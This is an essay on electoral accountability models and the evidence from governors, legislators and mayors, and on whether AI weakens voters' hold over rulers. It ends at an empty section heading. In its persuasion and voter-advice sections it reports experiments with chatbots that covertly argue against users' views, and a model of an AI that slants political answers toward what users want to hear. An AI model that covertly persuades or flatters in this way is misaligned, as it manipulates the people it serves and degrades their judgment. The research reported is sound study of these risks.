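# Electoral accountability models and whether AI weakens voters' hold over rulers

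## How the threat of losing office restrains a politician: Barro's 1973 model

Electoral accountability is the hold that voters have over rulers because they can remove them from office. Where it works, it gives even a purely self-interested ruler a reason to do what the public wants. Economists and political scientists study this incentive with political agency models, in which voters try to get a self-interested officeholder to act for them. Since 2025 some writers have argued that AI will weaken voters' hold because a state that can do without its citizens' work, taxes and military service would have less reason to answer to them. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Whether they are right depends partly on where the power of the vote comes from. The economist Robert Barro published the first political agency model in 1973, and it is still the simplest one for studying that question.

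The models treat voters as the principal, who wants something done, and the officeholder as the agent, who does it. The two want different things. An officeholder can gain from office at the public's expense, beyond the official salary, and economists call these gains rents. An employer would deal with this problem by writing a contract that ties pay to results. But politicians, as Timothy Besley remarks in *Paying Politicians*, almost never work under such contracts, and their main incentive is re-election.

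Voters can use that incentive by voting retrospectively, which means judging the incumbent's record and ignoring what candidates promise. They set a re-election threshold, a level of performance below which they remove the incumbent. Electoral control is the degree to which this threat brings the officeholder's conduct close to what voters want. Control is seldom complete, and one cause is moral hazard, which here means the officeholder's temptation to slack or steal when voters cannot fully see what he does. John Ferejohn built his 1986 model around this problem. Control is also incomplete in Barro's model, where voters see everything but still have to accept some rents.

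### An officeholder who gains from overspending

Barro, in *The Control of Politicians*, assumes that everyone has the same income and tastes. People consume private goods and a single public good, which the government provides. Each person pays an equal share of the taxes, and the budget balances. Everyone therefore wants spending to rise until one more unit of the public good is worth no more to a taxpayer than his share of its cost. Real voters disagree about how much the government should spend, but Barro left those disagreements out so that the only conflict in the model is between the public and its officeholder.

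The officeholder draws a salary and can also draw rents, which Barro calls political income. In the model, these rents come from overpaying the firms and workers who supply the government. A contractor overpaid for a road can return part of the money as a campaign contribution, business for the politician's law firm, lecture fees or the promise of a later job. More public spending brings more rent, but each extra unit adds less than the last, partly because larger sums are harder to hide. The officeholder enjoys the public good and pays his share of the taxes like everyone else, but extra spending also brings him rent, so without elections he would spend more than the public wants. M is the rent he would collect in that case.

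### The rents voters have to tolerate

Voters can use elections to push spending down. They set a ceiling and re-elect the incumbent only if spending stays under it. A lower ceiling leaves the incumbent a smaller rent. Suppose the ceiling allows a rent of R a year, and the incumbent wants one more term after this one.

If the politician ignores the ceiling, he collects M plus his salary s this term, loses the election, and earns the ordinary outside wage w next term. If he respects it, he collects only R plus s this term and wins. He then takes M plus s in his second term, because he will not run again and voters can no longer threaten him with losing office.

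Obedience therefore costs him M − R a year in this term. It gains him M + s − w a year in the next, which is the value of office: what holding it is worth compared with losing it. But the gain arrives a full term later. With a discount rate r and terms of T years, income one term away counts for only e^(−rT) of what the same income counts for today. He obeys as long as

M − R < (M + s − w)e^(−rT).

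Voters lower the ceiling until the two sides are all but equal. If they went any lower, the incumbent would give up on re-election and take everything. Solving for R gives the smallest rent that they can enforce:

R = M(1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s)e^(−rT).

The notation is a simplified version of Barro's. The formula applies as long as the rent it gives is higher than the rent at the public's preferred level of spending. Below that point, voters have no reason to push the rent lower.

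If M = 100, the salary equals outside pay, the discount rate is 5 percent and terms last four years, then e^(−0.2) is about 0.82 and the tolerated rent is about 18. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Case | Tolerated rent | Share of M |
|---|---|---|
| M = 100, four-year term, salary equal to outside pay | 18 | 18% |
| Eight-year term | 33 | 33% |
| Salary 10 above outside pay | 10 | 10% |
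| M = 200 | 36 | 18% |

In the first case, elections remove more than four fifths of the rent that the officeholder would otherwise take. Longer terms are bad for voters because they delay the punishment. Barro concluded that if elections cost nothing, voters should review the incumbent continuously. Using rough American figures of the time and a cost of about $5 per active voter for each election, he estimated that the best term was two to three years. The same figures implied that the best salary was probably negative.

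A higher salary restrains the officeholder by making office more valuable to keep. An extra 10 in pay cuts the rent by only about 8, but in Barro's model the public can still gain, because the officeholder collects his rent as a small fraction of a much larger amount of unwanted spending, and that spending falls too. If the salary were so low that M + s only just matched outside pay, the formula would give R = M, and elections would no longer restrain him because he would lose nothing by leaving office. Voters therefore have to keep the office worth more than the alternative.

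The tolerated rent is exactly proportional to M only when the salary equals outside pay. In that case, doubling M doubles the rent, because the temptation to grab everything and the penalty for doing so grow in proportion. When the salary is 10 above outside pay, doubling M raises the rent's share of M from about 10 percent to about 14 percent, because the fixed salary bonus is now smaller relative to the rents.

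The same reasoning applies to more than two terms. An incumbent who hopes to serve ten faces the same ceiling in each of the first nine. Voters set each new ceiling so that obeying it is worth no more to him than taking M and leaving, so winning re-election is always worth one term at M followed by outside pay.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include the source of the government's money, so R is the same whether an officeholder skims M from income taxes, oil royalties or the earnings of machines. Taxes fund the government in Barro's model, but their role is to give voters a reason to dislike overspending.

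Barro's model also leaves out citizens' power to stop working. It fixes each person's income and the number of taxpayers in advance, however badly the government behaves, so citizens can control the politician only by voting. In *Political Agency*, a set of lectures at MIT, Acemoglu (2017) presents a later model in which citizens also decide in each period how much to produce. Lower output leaves the politician less to steal, which makes it easier to keep him honest. People who fear that AI will weaken voters by making their labor dispensable are worried about losing this power to withhold work.

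Barro also assumes that the incumbent has no control over how elections are run. A constitution, for example, fixes how often they take place and who may stand. A defeated incumbent goes back to earning w. A ruler who could cancel the vote or ignore the result would not need to weigh R against M.

### The last term

An incumbent in his final term takes M, and nothing in the basic model stops him. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, argued that if everyone knows which term will be an officeholder's last, voters lose control over his earlier terms too. Voters know they cannot control him in his last term, so they will not re-elect him to it, however well he has behaved. He knows this too, so he has no reason to behave in the term before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first.

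Barro came close to saying this. He noted that voters choosing among newcomers would prefer the one who could serve longer, and he conceded in a footnote that choosing on this basis could conflict with rewarding incumbents for past performance. His formula holds only if voters keep rewarding past performance even when it no longer benefits them to do so.

One remedy, which Barro took from work on keeping law enforcers honest, is to hold back part of the reward as a pension that depends on good conduct in the final term. He thought political parties might do something similar by finding further appointments for former officeholders who had behaved well. Ferejohn instead removed the known end date. If the competitors for office are parties that last indefinitely, no election is their last, and they have to find internal incentives to keep their retiring members in line. Acemoglu works out a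 version with no final period, in which a politician who satisfies the voters can stay in office forever. The smallest rent that voters can enforce in that version has the same form as Barro's R, with total output in place of M.

Even that version is fragile, because all the candidates are alike and voters who remove a politician for stealing do not expect a better replacement. They neither gain nor lose by carrying out the threat, and Acemoglu points out that the arrangement may fail if replacing a politician is costly.

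### Evidence from American governors

Many US states bar governors from running again after one or two terms, so at any time some governors can seek re-election and others, the lame ducks, are known to be in their last term. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared the two groups between 1950 and 1986. They found that taxes, spending and other policies responded to a binding term limit when the governor was a Democrat. Overall, taxes and spending per head were higher under lame ducks, which is the direction Barro's model predicts. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Besley and Case added that the Democratic party seemed to suffer at the polls afterwards. This bears on the reply about parties, because the party apparently had a motive to restrain its departing governors but did not restrain them enough to remove the difference.

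When Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, the gap between lame ducks and other governors had gradually disappeared. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). In the early postwar decades, most lame ducks were in their first and only term. As states relaxed their limits, more lame ducks were in a second term, so voters had already had a chance to remove the incompetent ones, and those who were re-elected had learned the job. Their greater competence masked the effect of their weaker incentives.

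To separate the two, Alt and colleagues used data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. First-term governors who could run again spent about 5 percent less per head and taxed about 4 percent less than first-term governors who could not. Their states' economies also grew nearly 0.7 percentage points faster a year, a difference of about a quarter of the average growth rate. Second-term lame ducks taxed and spent less than first-term lame ducks, by a similar margin. The 14 states were disproportionately southern, but Alt and colleagues found almost no difference between the South and the rest. Readers who do not regard low taxes as good government may prefer to rely on the growth figure.

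In *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) estimated an agency model from the records of 93 governors in 32 states with two-term limits, nearly all of them in office between 1978 and 2014. They measured performance with job-approval polls. In their model, "good" governors always work hard, and "bad" ones do so only if they gain from it. They estimated that about 52 percent of governors were good. Hard work raised a governor's chance of re-election by 27 points, from 45 percent to 72 percent, so a bad governor works hard only if he minds the effort less than he would mind losing 27 percent of the value of a term in office. By their estimate, 27 percent of bad governors worked hard in their first term. Voters were 4.2 percent better off under a two-term limit than they would have been under a one-term limit. About two thirds of that gain came from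 discipline and the rest from keeping better governors.

That is much weaker than the control in Barro's model, where the threat binds every incumbent who could win another term. Luck explains much of the difference. Barro's officeholder is certain to lose if he exceeds the ceiling, whereas an American governor who shirks still wins nearly half the time. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the cost of effort is spread evenly between zero and the full value of a term. Since Aruoba and colleagues express that cost as a share of the value of office, we cannot infer from their numbers what would happen if office became more lucrative.

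The evidence fits Barro's advice on term length less well. In 1983 Argentina randomly assigned 254 members of its lower house to terms of two or four years, and in 2001, after a constitutional reform, a similar draw gave senators terms of two, four or six years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that legislators with shorter terms worked less, judging by attendance, committee work, speeches and bills. Barro's formula predicts the opposite. Aruoba and colleagues' explanation is that effort takes time to pay off, so legislators with longer terms have more time to benefit from it. An officeholder can take a rent immediately, so short terms may curb theft while also discouraging work.

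Besley restates Barro's argument that a higher wage makes office more valuable, and so makes it easier to hold politicians to what voters want. There is little evidence for this effect. Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini studied Italian mayors, using breaks in the rules that set their wages, and found that better-paid mayors performed better. But Alt and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from more competent people winning office, and little of it from a stronger wish to keep the job. Barro's formula leaves out the effect of pay on who wins office because it assumes all candidates are the same.

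## What voters can observe and agree on: Ferejohn's 1986 model

In Barro's model, voters can see whether an officeholder has obeyed them, but real voters mostly see results, such as whether wages rose or the hospital had a free bed. Results depend on luck as well as the politician's effort, so a politician who has done nothing can blame a war or a foreign recession. Ferejohn worked out how much control voters keep when they cannot check such excuses.

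### When the incumbent tries and when he gives up

At the start of each term, the incumbent learns how favorable conditions are, which Ferejohn represents by a random number θ. The incumbent then chooses his effort a. Voters never see θ or a. They see only his performance, the product aθ, and re-elect him if it reaches a threshold K. Office is worth W to him each term, counting both salary and rents, and effort reduces his payoff.

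Reaching the threshold takes an effort of K/θ, and the incumbent never does more than that because extra performance earns him nothing. A little effort is enough in good conditions, but he needs more as conditions worsen, and beyond some point the effort outweighs the value of staying in office. He then does nothing, receives W for the current term and accepts defeat, even though he could have won. A higher threshold therefore improves the performance of an incumbent who tries, but makes him give up more often.

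Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that effort costs exactly its own amount, and that a defeated incumbent never returns. Office is worth 0.5 a term, and a payoff one term away counts for 0.9 of its value today. Let V be the value of starting a term in office, including the chance of later terms. Winning re-election is then worth 0.9V, and the incumbent tries whenever K/θ is no more than that. This happens with probability 1 − K/(0.9V), so voters can expect a performance of

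K(1 − K/(0.9V)).

If V is taken as given, the best threshold is K = 0.45V, and the incumbent tries exactly half the time. To find V, add what he gets this term to what he gains on average by trying:

V = 0.5 + 0.45V − K ln 2.

The last term is his average effort. The solution is V ≈ 0.58 and K ≈ 0.26. In perfect conditions (θ = 1), he reaches the threshold with an effort of 0.26. At θ = 0.5 he needs 0.52, which is exactly what re-election is worth to him. In worse conditions he makes no effort. Voters therefore get 0.26 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.13 per term in office.

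Voters would do much better if they could see θ. They could then demand the same effort in good times and bad, and in this example the incumbent would supply effort of 0.45 every term to keep his job. Average performance would be about 0.23.

### Where the voters' leverage comes from

A more valuable office lets voters ask for more, as a higher salary does in Barro's model. Doubling W in the example doubles K to 0.52. But if effort has a maximum, so does the amount voters can usefully ask for. Ferejohn's version caps effort at 1, so voters gain nothing by asking for more than 0.5, and politicians keep any further increase in the value of office.

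In Barro's model, larger rents also tempt an incumbent more to take everything now. Ferejohn's incumbent collects the same W this term whether he works or not, so a more lucrative office only increases what he would lose by being voted out. Whether voters benefit from a more lucrative office therefore depends on how much of the money an incumbent can get only by misbehaving.

Voters have less control over a governing party that expects to return soon after a defeat. In a pure two-party system, the loser returns as soon as its rival is voted out, so defeat is a weaker punishment. In the example, Ferejohn's threshold drops from 0.26 to about 0.17. He concluded that voters are better off with several parties, or if they punish individual politicians and never return to office anyone who governed badly.

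Voters in this model have no reason to believe challengers' promises, because a challenger who wins will face the same temptations as the incumbent. Challengers matter only because they are available to replace the incumbent. Ferejohn wrote that the existence of willing office-seekers gives the voter "whatever leverage he has on the incumbent." This leverage requires an office attractive enough to draw challengers, and challengers who do not collude with the incumbent. It does not require voters to have economic value to the ruler. Ferejohn suggested that one-party states preserve opportunities for collusion by controlling who may enter politics.

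### A correction to the thresholds

Ferejohn's solution contains a mistake that no one corrected in print until Gieczewski and Li's *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment* (2023). Ferejohn chose the threshold for each term by its effect on that term alone, taking the value of office as given. But a high threshold in the fifth term makes that term harder to survive and so less worth reaching, which gives the incumbent less reason to work in the first four. Ferejohn's condition leaves out this effect, so it is right only for the first term, which has no earlier terms to affect.

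Voters do better if they start out demanding and become more lenient. The incumbent works hard early because he is working for a comfortable future. For the example above, Gieczewski and Li's equations give these figures:

| Term | Best threshold | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|
| Ferejohn's solution, every term | 0.26 | 50% |
| Corrected, first term | 0.295 | 50% |
| Corrected, second term | 0.233 | 62% |
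| Corrected, third term | 0.211 | 66% |
| Corrected, long run | 0.200 | 68% |

The correction raises voters' total discounted payoff by only about 6 percent, and it requires them to commit to future thresholds. If they can commit only to the current term's threshold, Ferejohn's constant threshold is correct, and Gieczewski and Li point out that Barro's solution needs the same assumption. Ferejohn's conclusions about the value of office and returning parties still hold after the correction, under some further assumptions.

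The thresholds in the table depend on the date, so a newcomer who takes over in the tenth term also faces the lenient threshold. In *Political accountability under moral hazard*, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2025) let voters consider an incumbent's whole record. According to Gieczewski and Li, the best rule in that model can eventually give a politician complete job security. Rising re-election rates and slipping standards are therefore poor evidence that voters are losing control, because voters who were managing their politicians as well as possible could produce the same pattern.

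### Divided voters

So far the model has treated the voters as one person. Ferejohn next supposed that the incumbent divides what he produces among many voters, and that each voter votes to re-elect him only if her own share is large enough. The voters then lose all control over him.

The incumbent needs only a majority, so he satisfies the voters who demand least and gives the rest nothing. If three voters each demand 0.10, he satisfies two of them and gives the third nothing. Had she demanded 0.09, he would have included her and dropped one of the others, who would then have the same reason to undercut her. As long as the majority receives anything, someone outside it can gain by asking for slightly less, so voters keep lowering their demands until everyone demands zero. The incumbent then wins without doing any work. A challenger cannot help by promising voters more, because nothing would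 make him keep the promise after the election.

The remedy is for all voters to judge the incumbent by total performance. He can then no longer win votes by moving benefits from one person to another, so he faces the same problem and threshold as before. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and Ferejohn cited research suggesting that it is common. But voters still have to agree on a standard, and candidates will try to tempt groups of them away from it. In *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, Achen (2012) doubted that an electorate of 150 million could coordinate on enforcing anything.

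The collapse to zero is an extreme case because it requires a government that can target everything it produces at individuals. No government can provide clean air or a sound currency to only 51 percent of the population.

### Voters who punish bad luck

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels object that real voters punish rulers for events that no ruler controls. Achen gives the example of Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, who correctly predicted that his party would lose an election because of the dismal harvest of 1879. Most studies also find that voters respond only to the last year or two. Using data from 37 American states outside the South, Achen and Bartels found that voters seem to have ignored the income they gained in Franklin Roosevelt's first three years. A government that knows this can reward its friends for two years and then try to win over the public.

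The voters in Ferejohn's model also punish bad luck, which partly answers this criticism. In the worked example, they remove every incumbent who faces conditions below 0.5, even though he does not control them. Voters cannot check what conditions were, so if they accepted bad conditions as an excuse, every incumbent would use it. That governments lose votes in hard times therefore does not show that voters are foolish or that elections fail to discipline politicians.

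This reply works only for luck that voters cannot see. Voters can see a drought, so they could allow for it and judge the government on its response. The reply also doesn't excuse short memories, because voters who forget the early years of a term barely police them. But elections can still discipline politicians when voters make many errors, as long as effort improves an incumbent's chances of reelection. Aruoba and colleagues estimated that it does for American governors.

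### Opaque government and personalized benefits

AI could weaken voters' control by making government harder to judge. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn of what they call unauditable authority. They argue that the opacity of AI systems, the number of decisions and restricted access to the systems will together overwhelm the bodies that oversee governments.

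Opacity about how officials reach decisions does no direct harm in Ferejohn's model, because voters never see the incumbent's work anyway. Automation becomes dangerous when it hides results. A person whose benefit claim a computer wrongly rejects knows about her own case, but she may have no way of learning whether there were ten such cases or a hundred thousand. Voters who cannot find out the total harm cannot judge the incumbent on overall performance, so they judge by how they themselves fared.

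The result on divided voters also suggests a more deliberate strategy, in which a government with good enough predictions about each household offers a tax credit here and a faster permit there, winning a majority while giving away as little as possible. Governments have always targeted benefits at groups, but AI could make it practical to target individuals, which would bring real politics closer to the case in which voters have no control. This is an inference from the model, and no one has observed it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested messages rather than benefits, and found that AI-written messages aimed at particular people had little more effect than a single generic one.

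### Persuasion

An incumbent who has missed the threshold might instead persuade voters that he reached it, and AI is now very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

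AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A government with a bad record would therefore lose little persuasive power if its chatbots made false claims.

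When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An incumbent would therefore have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before the vote, and voters' short memories make a late effort more worthwhile.

He would also have to get them to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments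 probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

A covert effect of 1 point could still decide a close election if a company or government applied it to a whole electorate in one direction. But both experiments measured opinions about policies, whereas an incumbent with a poor record has to change people's judgment of how the country is doing. That is probably harder, because people can judge from their own wages and waiting times. There is also little sign that AI has swung real elections. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. In November 2026, Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments.

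### Help for voters

AI also makes it easier to check on politicians. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants. People who used AI to look into political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false, and they gained about as much as people who used ordinary internet search. Voters have had search engines for decades, so any improvement in electoral control would have to come from people checking things they would not have bothered to search for.

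Page's other example comes closer to giving Ferejohn's voters the information they lack. In 2016 Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones. An expense claim is the politician's own act, not a result partly shaped by luck, so he can't blame it on bad conditions. In the worked example, voters who could separate conduct from luck raised average performance from 0.13 to about 0.23. However, expenses are only a small part of a politician's conduct, and exposing a false claim disciplines him only if enough voters hear of it and care. The same software could do more good if it tracked contracts, where Barro thought the rents were.

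Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* that before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had used a chatbot to help decide their vote, and one in seven were open to it. This advice may be biased. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels, which leads it to tilt its answers toward what the user would like to believe. They show that users who recognize this can correct for the political slant but still learn less, because the answers depend less on the facts. For example, a supporter of the government who asks about its record would hear too little about its failures.

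But if millions of people put that question to the same few systems, they might come to judge the government by the same standard. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this convergence dangerous because people would be agreeing on a model's assumptions instead of on shared evidence. In Ferejohn's model, it could also help, since divided voters need a common measure of performance and have no obvious way to agree on one. Much would then depend on where the systems get their information. The political economist Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five AI models which party to support in a Japanese election. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, APARC, reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Hall and Miyazaki attribute this largely to which sources the models could retrieve.

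## Whether rulers funded by AI instead of taxpayers need voters less

Writers on gradual disempowerment think that much of voters' power comes from the state's need for them rather than from the ballot. If they are right, AI could weaken voters without any change to the electoral system.

### From needing people to needing machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because of explicit mechanisms, such as elections, and partly because states depend on their people. A government whose people are sick or badly educated collects less tax. If its people hate it, workers may strike and soldiers may disobey. This dependence gives even a dictator some reason to look after his subjects, and in a democracy it adds to the pressure from elections.

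Earlier machines mostly made workers more productive, but AI could replace people in many of the state's functions at once. Kulveit and colleagues consider the effects on tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. They expect AI to produce a growing share of output and therefore of tax revenue. The government would then gain less from educating people and more from whatever makes AI profitable. It would also lose less if citizens stopped cooperating, so it could reduce their political power more easily. Rulers would have less and less reason to keep elections meaningful, though elections may continue.

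The argument relies on a view of how people won the vote. The political scientist Carles Boix writes that industrialization changed employment and raised living standards, and so helped bring about mass politics and arguably modern representative democracy. The essay *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* explains the connection by saying that citizens gained leverage, because they had many new ways to punish rulers who ignored them. It also concedes that scholars don't agree on a single theory of what caused democracy.

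One theory holds that the vote is valuable to people because it would outlast a temporary loss of the leverage they used to win it. In the formal model of *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, elites share just enough wealth to prevent a revolution. The threat of revolution soon passes, so their promise to keep sharing is not credible. Elites make it credible by extending the vote, which is hard to take back. The paper cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European states between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution threatened. No one knows whether the vote would also outlast a permanent loss of leverage.

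### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. Governments would then resemble rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. They would stop investing in schools and welfare because the investment would no longer pay off. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because an oil state still needs some workers and its oil will run out.

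The two arguments differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to control the powerful states and companies, at least for a while, and worry that these people will neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top may gradually lose influence to the systems they rely on.

Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken democracy. Drago and Laine's remedy therefore works only if elections survive voters' loss of economic leverage. They add that incentives influence societies but don't determine what happens, because institutions and cultures are slow to change.

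### Why voters could still remove him

If voters can still choose freely, they can remove a ruler no matter who pays the taxes. Neither Barro's formula nor Ferejohn's threshold depends on where the government's money comes from. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, similarly holds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

A state could still become less accountable if it stopped depending on taxpayers. AI revenue might give rulers more money to take or make citizens less watchful. It might also give rulers less to lose by restricting political rights, the only one of these effects that threatens elections themselves.

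### Work as a lever

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, extended Barro's and Ferejohn's models to include citizens' power to withhold work. In each period, citizens decide how much to work. The politician then divides what they have produced between his own rents, their consumption and investment, and he can take all of it for himself. Finally, the citizens vote on whether to keep him.

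He holds back only if the rents he expects from staying are worth at least as much to him as the whole of current output. Suppose that he receives a constant rent x, values money in proportion to its amount, and counts income one period away at a fraction δ of its value today. With output Y, the condition is

x/(1 − δ) ≥ Y, so x ≥ (1 − δ)Y.

If δ is 0.8, voters have to let the politician keep a fifth of output. He takes 20 in rent from an output of 100 and another 0.2 from each further unit, which discourages work as a 20 percent tax would. Voters therefore do best by producing a little less than they otherwise would. They lose almost nothing by skipping the last hour of work, which was barely worth the effort, and the politician's rent falls. Acemoglu and colleagues show that voters can eventually stop holding back output if they promise larger rewards for long service and the politician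 is at least as patient as they are, but that they can never stop if he is less patient.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their example can be adapted to show what it might do. If machines produced another 100 that citizens could not withhold, the politician could steal 200, so voters would have to allow him 40. Even if everyone stopped working, he would still collect 20, so citizens would lose much of their power to make stealing less attractive by working less. Voters would still hold him to a fifth of output, though, and citizens would keep 160 instead of 80. In this model, AI increases what voters must let the politician take but does not end their control over him. The result depends on the politician losing access to the machines when he loses the vote.

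Formal work on AI and government has mostly studied other mechanisms. Gomes (2026) models a government that keeps control by investing in digital surveillance, and finds that deep autocracy can coexist with fast AI progress if the surveillance works well. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that hand decisions to AI until people no longer have the expertise to contest them. People still vote in that scenario, but power has moved elsewhere. The mechanisms involve the attention and skills of institutions, so the simulation doesn't show whether voters who dislike the result could elect someone to reverse it.

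### More money to take

The best evidence on how extra money affects electoral control comes from Brazil. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) starts from a model in which a mayor divides a budget between rents and public services. Voters see the services but not the rents or the mayor's competence, so they judge him by how much he delivers with the money available.

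A larger budget makes theft harder to notice. Suppose voters expect a mayor with a budget of 100 to take 10. If he takes 20, he delivers 80 worth of services where they expected 90, and he looks about 11 percent less competent than he is. With a budget of 200, the same extra theft makes him look only about 5 percent less competent, so he steals more. In the model, the chance to steal more also attracts less able candidates, and weaker opponents make stealing even safer.

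Brazil's federal government gives municipalities more money once their population passes certain thresholds. Brollo and colleagues compared places just above and just below them, which should otherwise be alike. They measured corruption with the findings of random federal audits. A 10 percent increase in transfers had these effects:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Municipalities with any corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 |
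| Municipalities with severe corruption | +7.3 |
| Mayor's opponents with a college degree | −2.7 |
| Incumbent's chance of re-election | +4 |

They also found signs that voters punished exposed corruption less where transfers were larger, as the model predicts. Together, these results are good evidence that a windfall can weaken electoral control while elections continue as usual. Voters may still gain from the money overall. Brollo and colleagues cite work by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger transfers in the 1980s raised school spending and literacy.

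The study compares larger transfers with smaller ones, so it does not show that untaxed money is worse than the same amount of tax revenue. In its model, a bigger budget makes theft harder to detect wherever the money came from. An AI boom that doubled ordinary tax receipts could therefore do as much damage as an equal amount of untaxed money, unless taxpayers watch their own money more closely.

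### Whether taxpayers are more watchful

Rentier-state theory predicts that rulers need voters less when their money doesn't come from taxes, and experiments have tested this on individuals. Laura Paler (2013) used a public awareness campaign in an Indonesian district to lead some participants to think of the local budget as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more likely to monitor the budget and to act against the incumbent. But once participants learned how the government spent the money, the windfall group cared just as much about misuse.

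Lucy Martin ran games in Uganda in which players could pay to punish a leader who kept too much of a common fund. Players punished more readily when the fund came out of money they already held than when it came from outside. Martin attributes this to people feeling a loss more strongly than a missed gain. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues, including Martin, then compared taxes directly with oil and aid money in experiments in Ghana and Uganda, and found little difference in people's willingness to hold leaders to account.

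Taxation, then, may make people somewhat more watchful, but not reliably. Paler's result also suggests that a government could make people more watchful at little expense, without taxing them, by publishing what it does with its AI revenue. And people who lose their jobs to AI can still see how long hospital queues are, and voters in Ferejohn's model judge rulers on results of this kind.

### The cost of cutting back political rights

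Kulveit and colleagues' strongest point concerns the rules of elections, which Barro and Ferejohn take as fixed. Suppose that workers provide all of a government's revenue of 100, and that strikes against a postponed election would cost it a quarter of what they provide. A ruler who values postponement at 10 will hold the election on time, because the strikes would cost him 25. If AI provides 80 of the 100, the same strikes would cost him only 5, so he will postpone it. The same calculation applies to smaller steps, such as closing a newspaper or barring a rival candidate. Voters could still remove a ruler who began taking such steps, but they would have to notice and agree in time.

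Most of the evidence on whether revenue affects rulers in this way comes from oil. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mislead, because countries differ in lasting ways that could explain both their reliance on oil and their politics. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, some as far back as 1800. In the 2009 version of the study, they reported that growing dependence on resources neither undermined democracy nor held back transitions to it.

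Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democratic transitions since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This fits rentier-state theory, because the harm appears once the money reaches the ruler. By the same logic, AI profits that stay with companies would not turn a government into a rentier, although they might give the companies political power.

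Andersen and Ross's finding is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, while the worry about AI is mainly that existing democracies will decay. Drago and Laine cite a more relevant study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Even among autocrats, revenue alone does not determine how well people live. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people there are still extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible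 threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect and defeat a revolt more easily.

### Norway and pensioners

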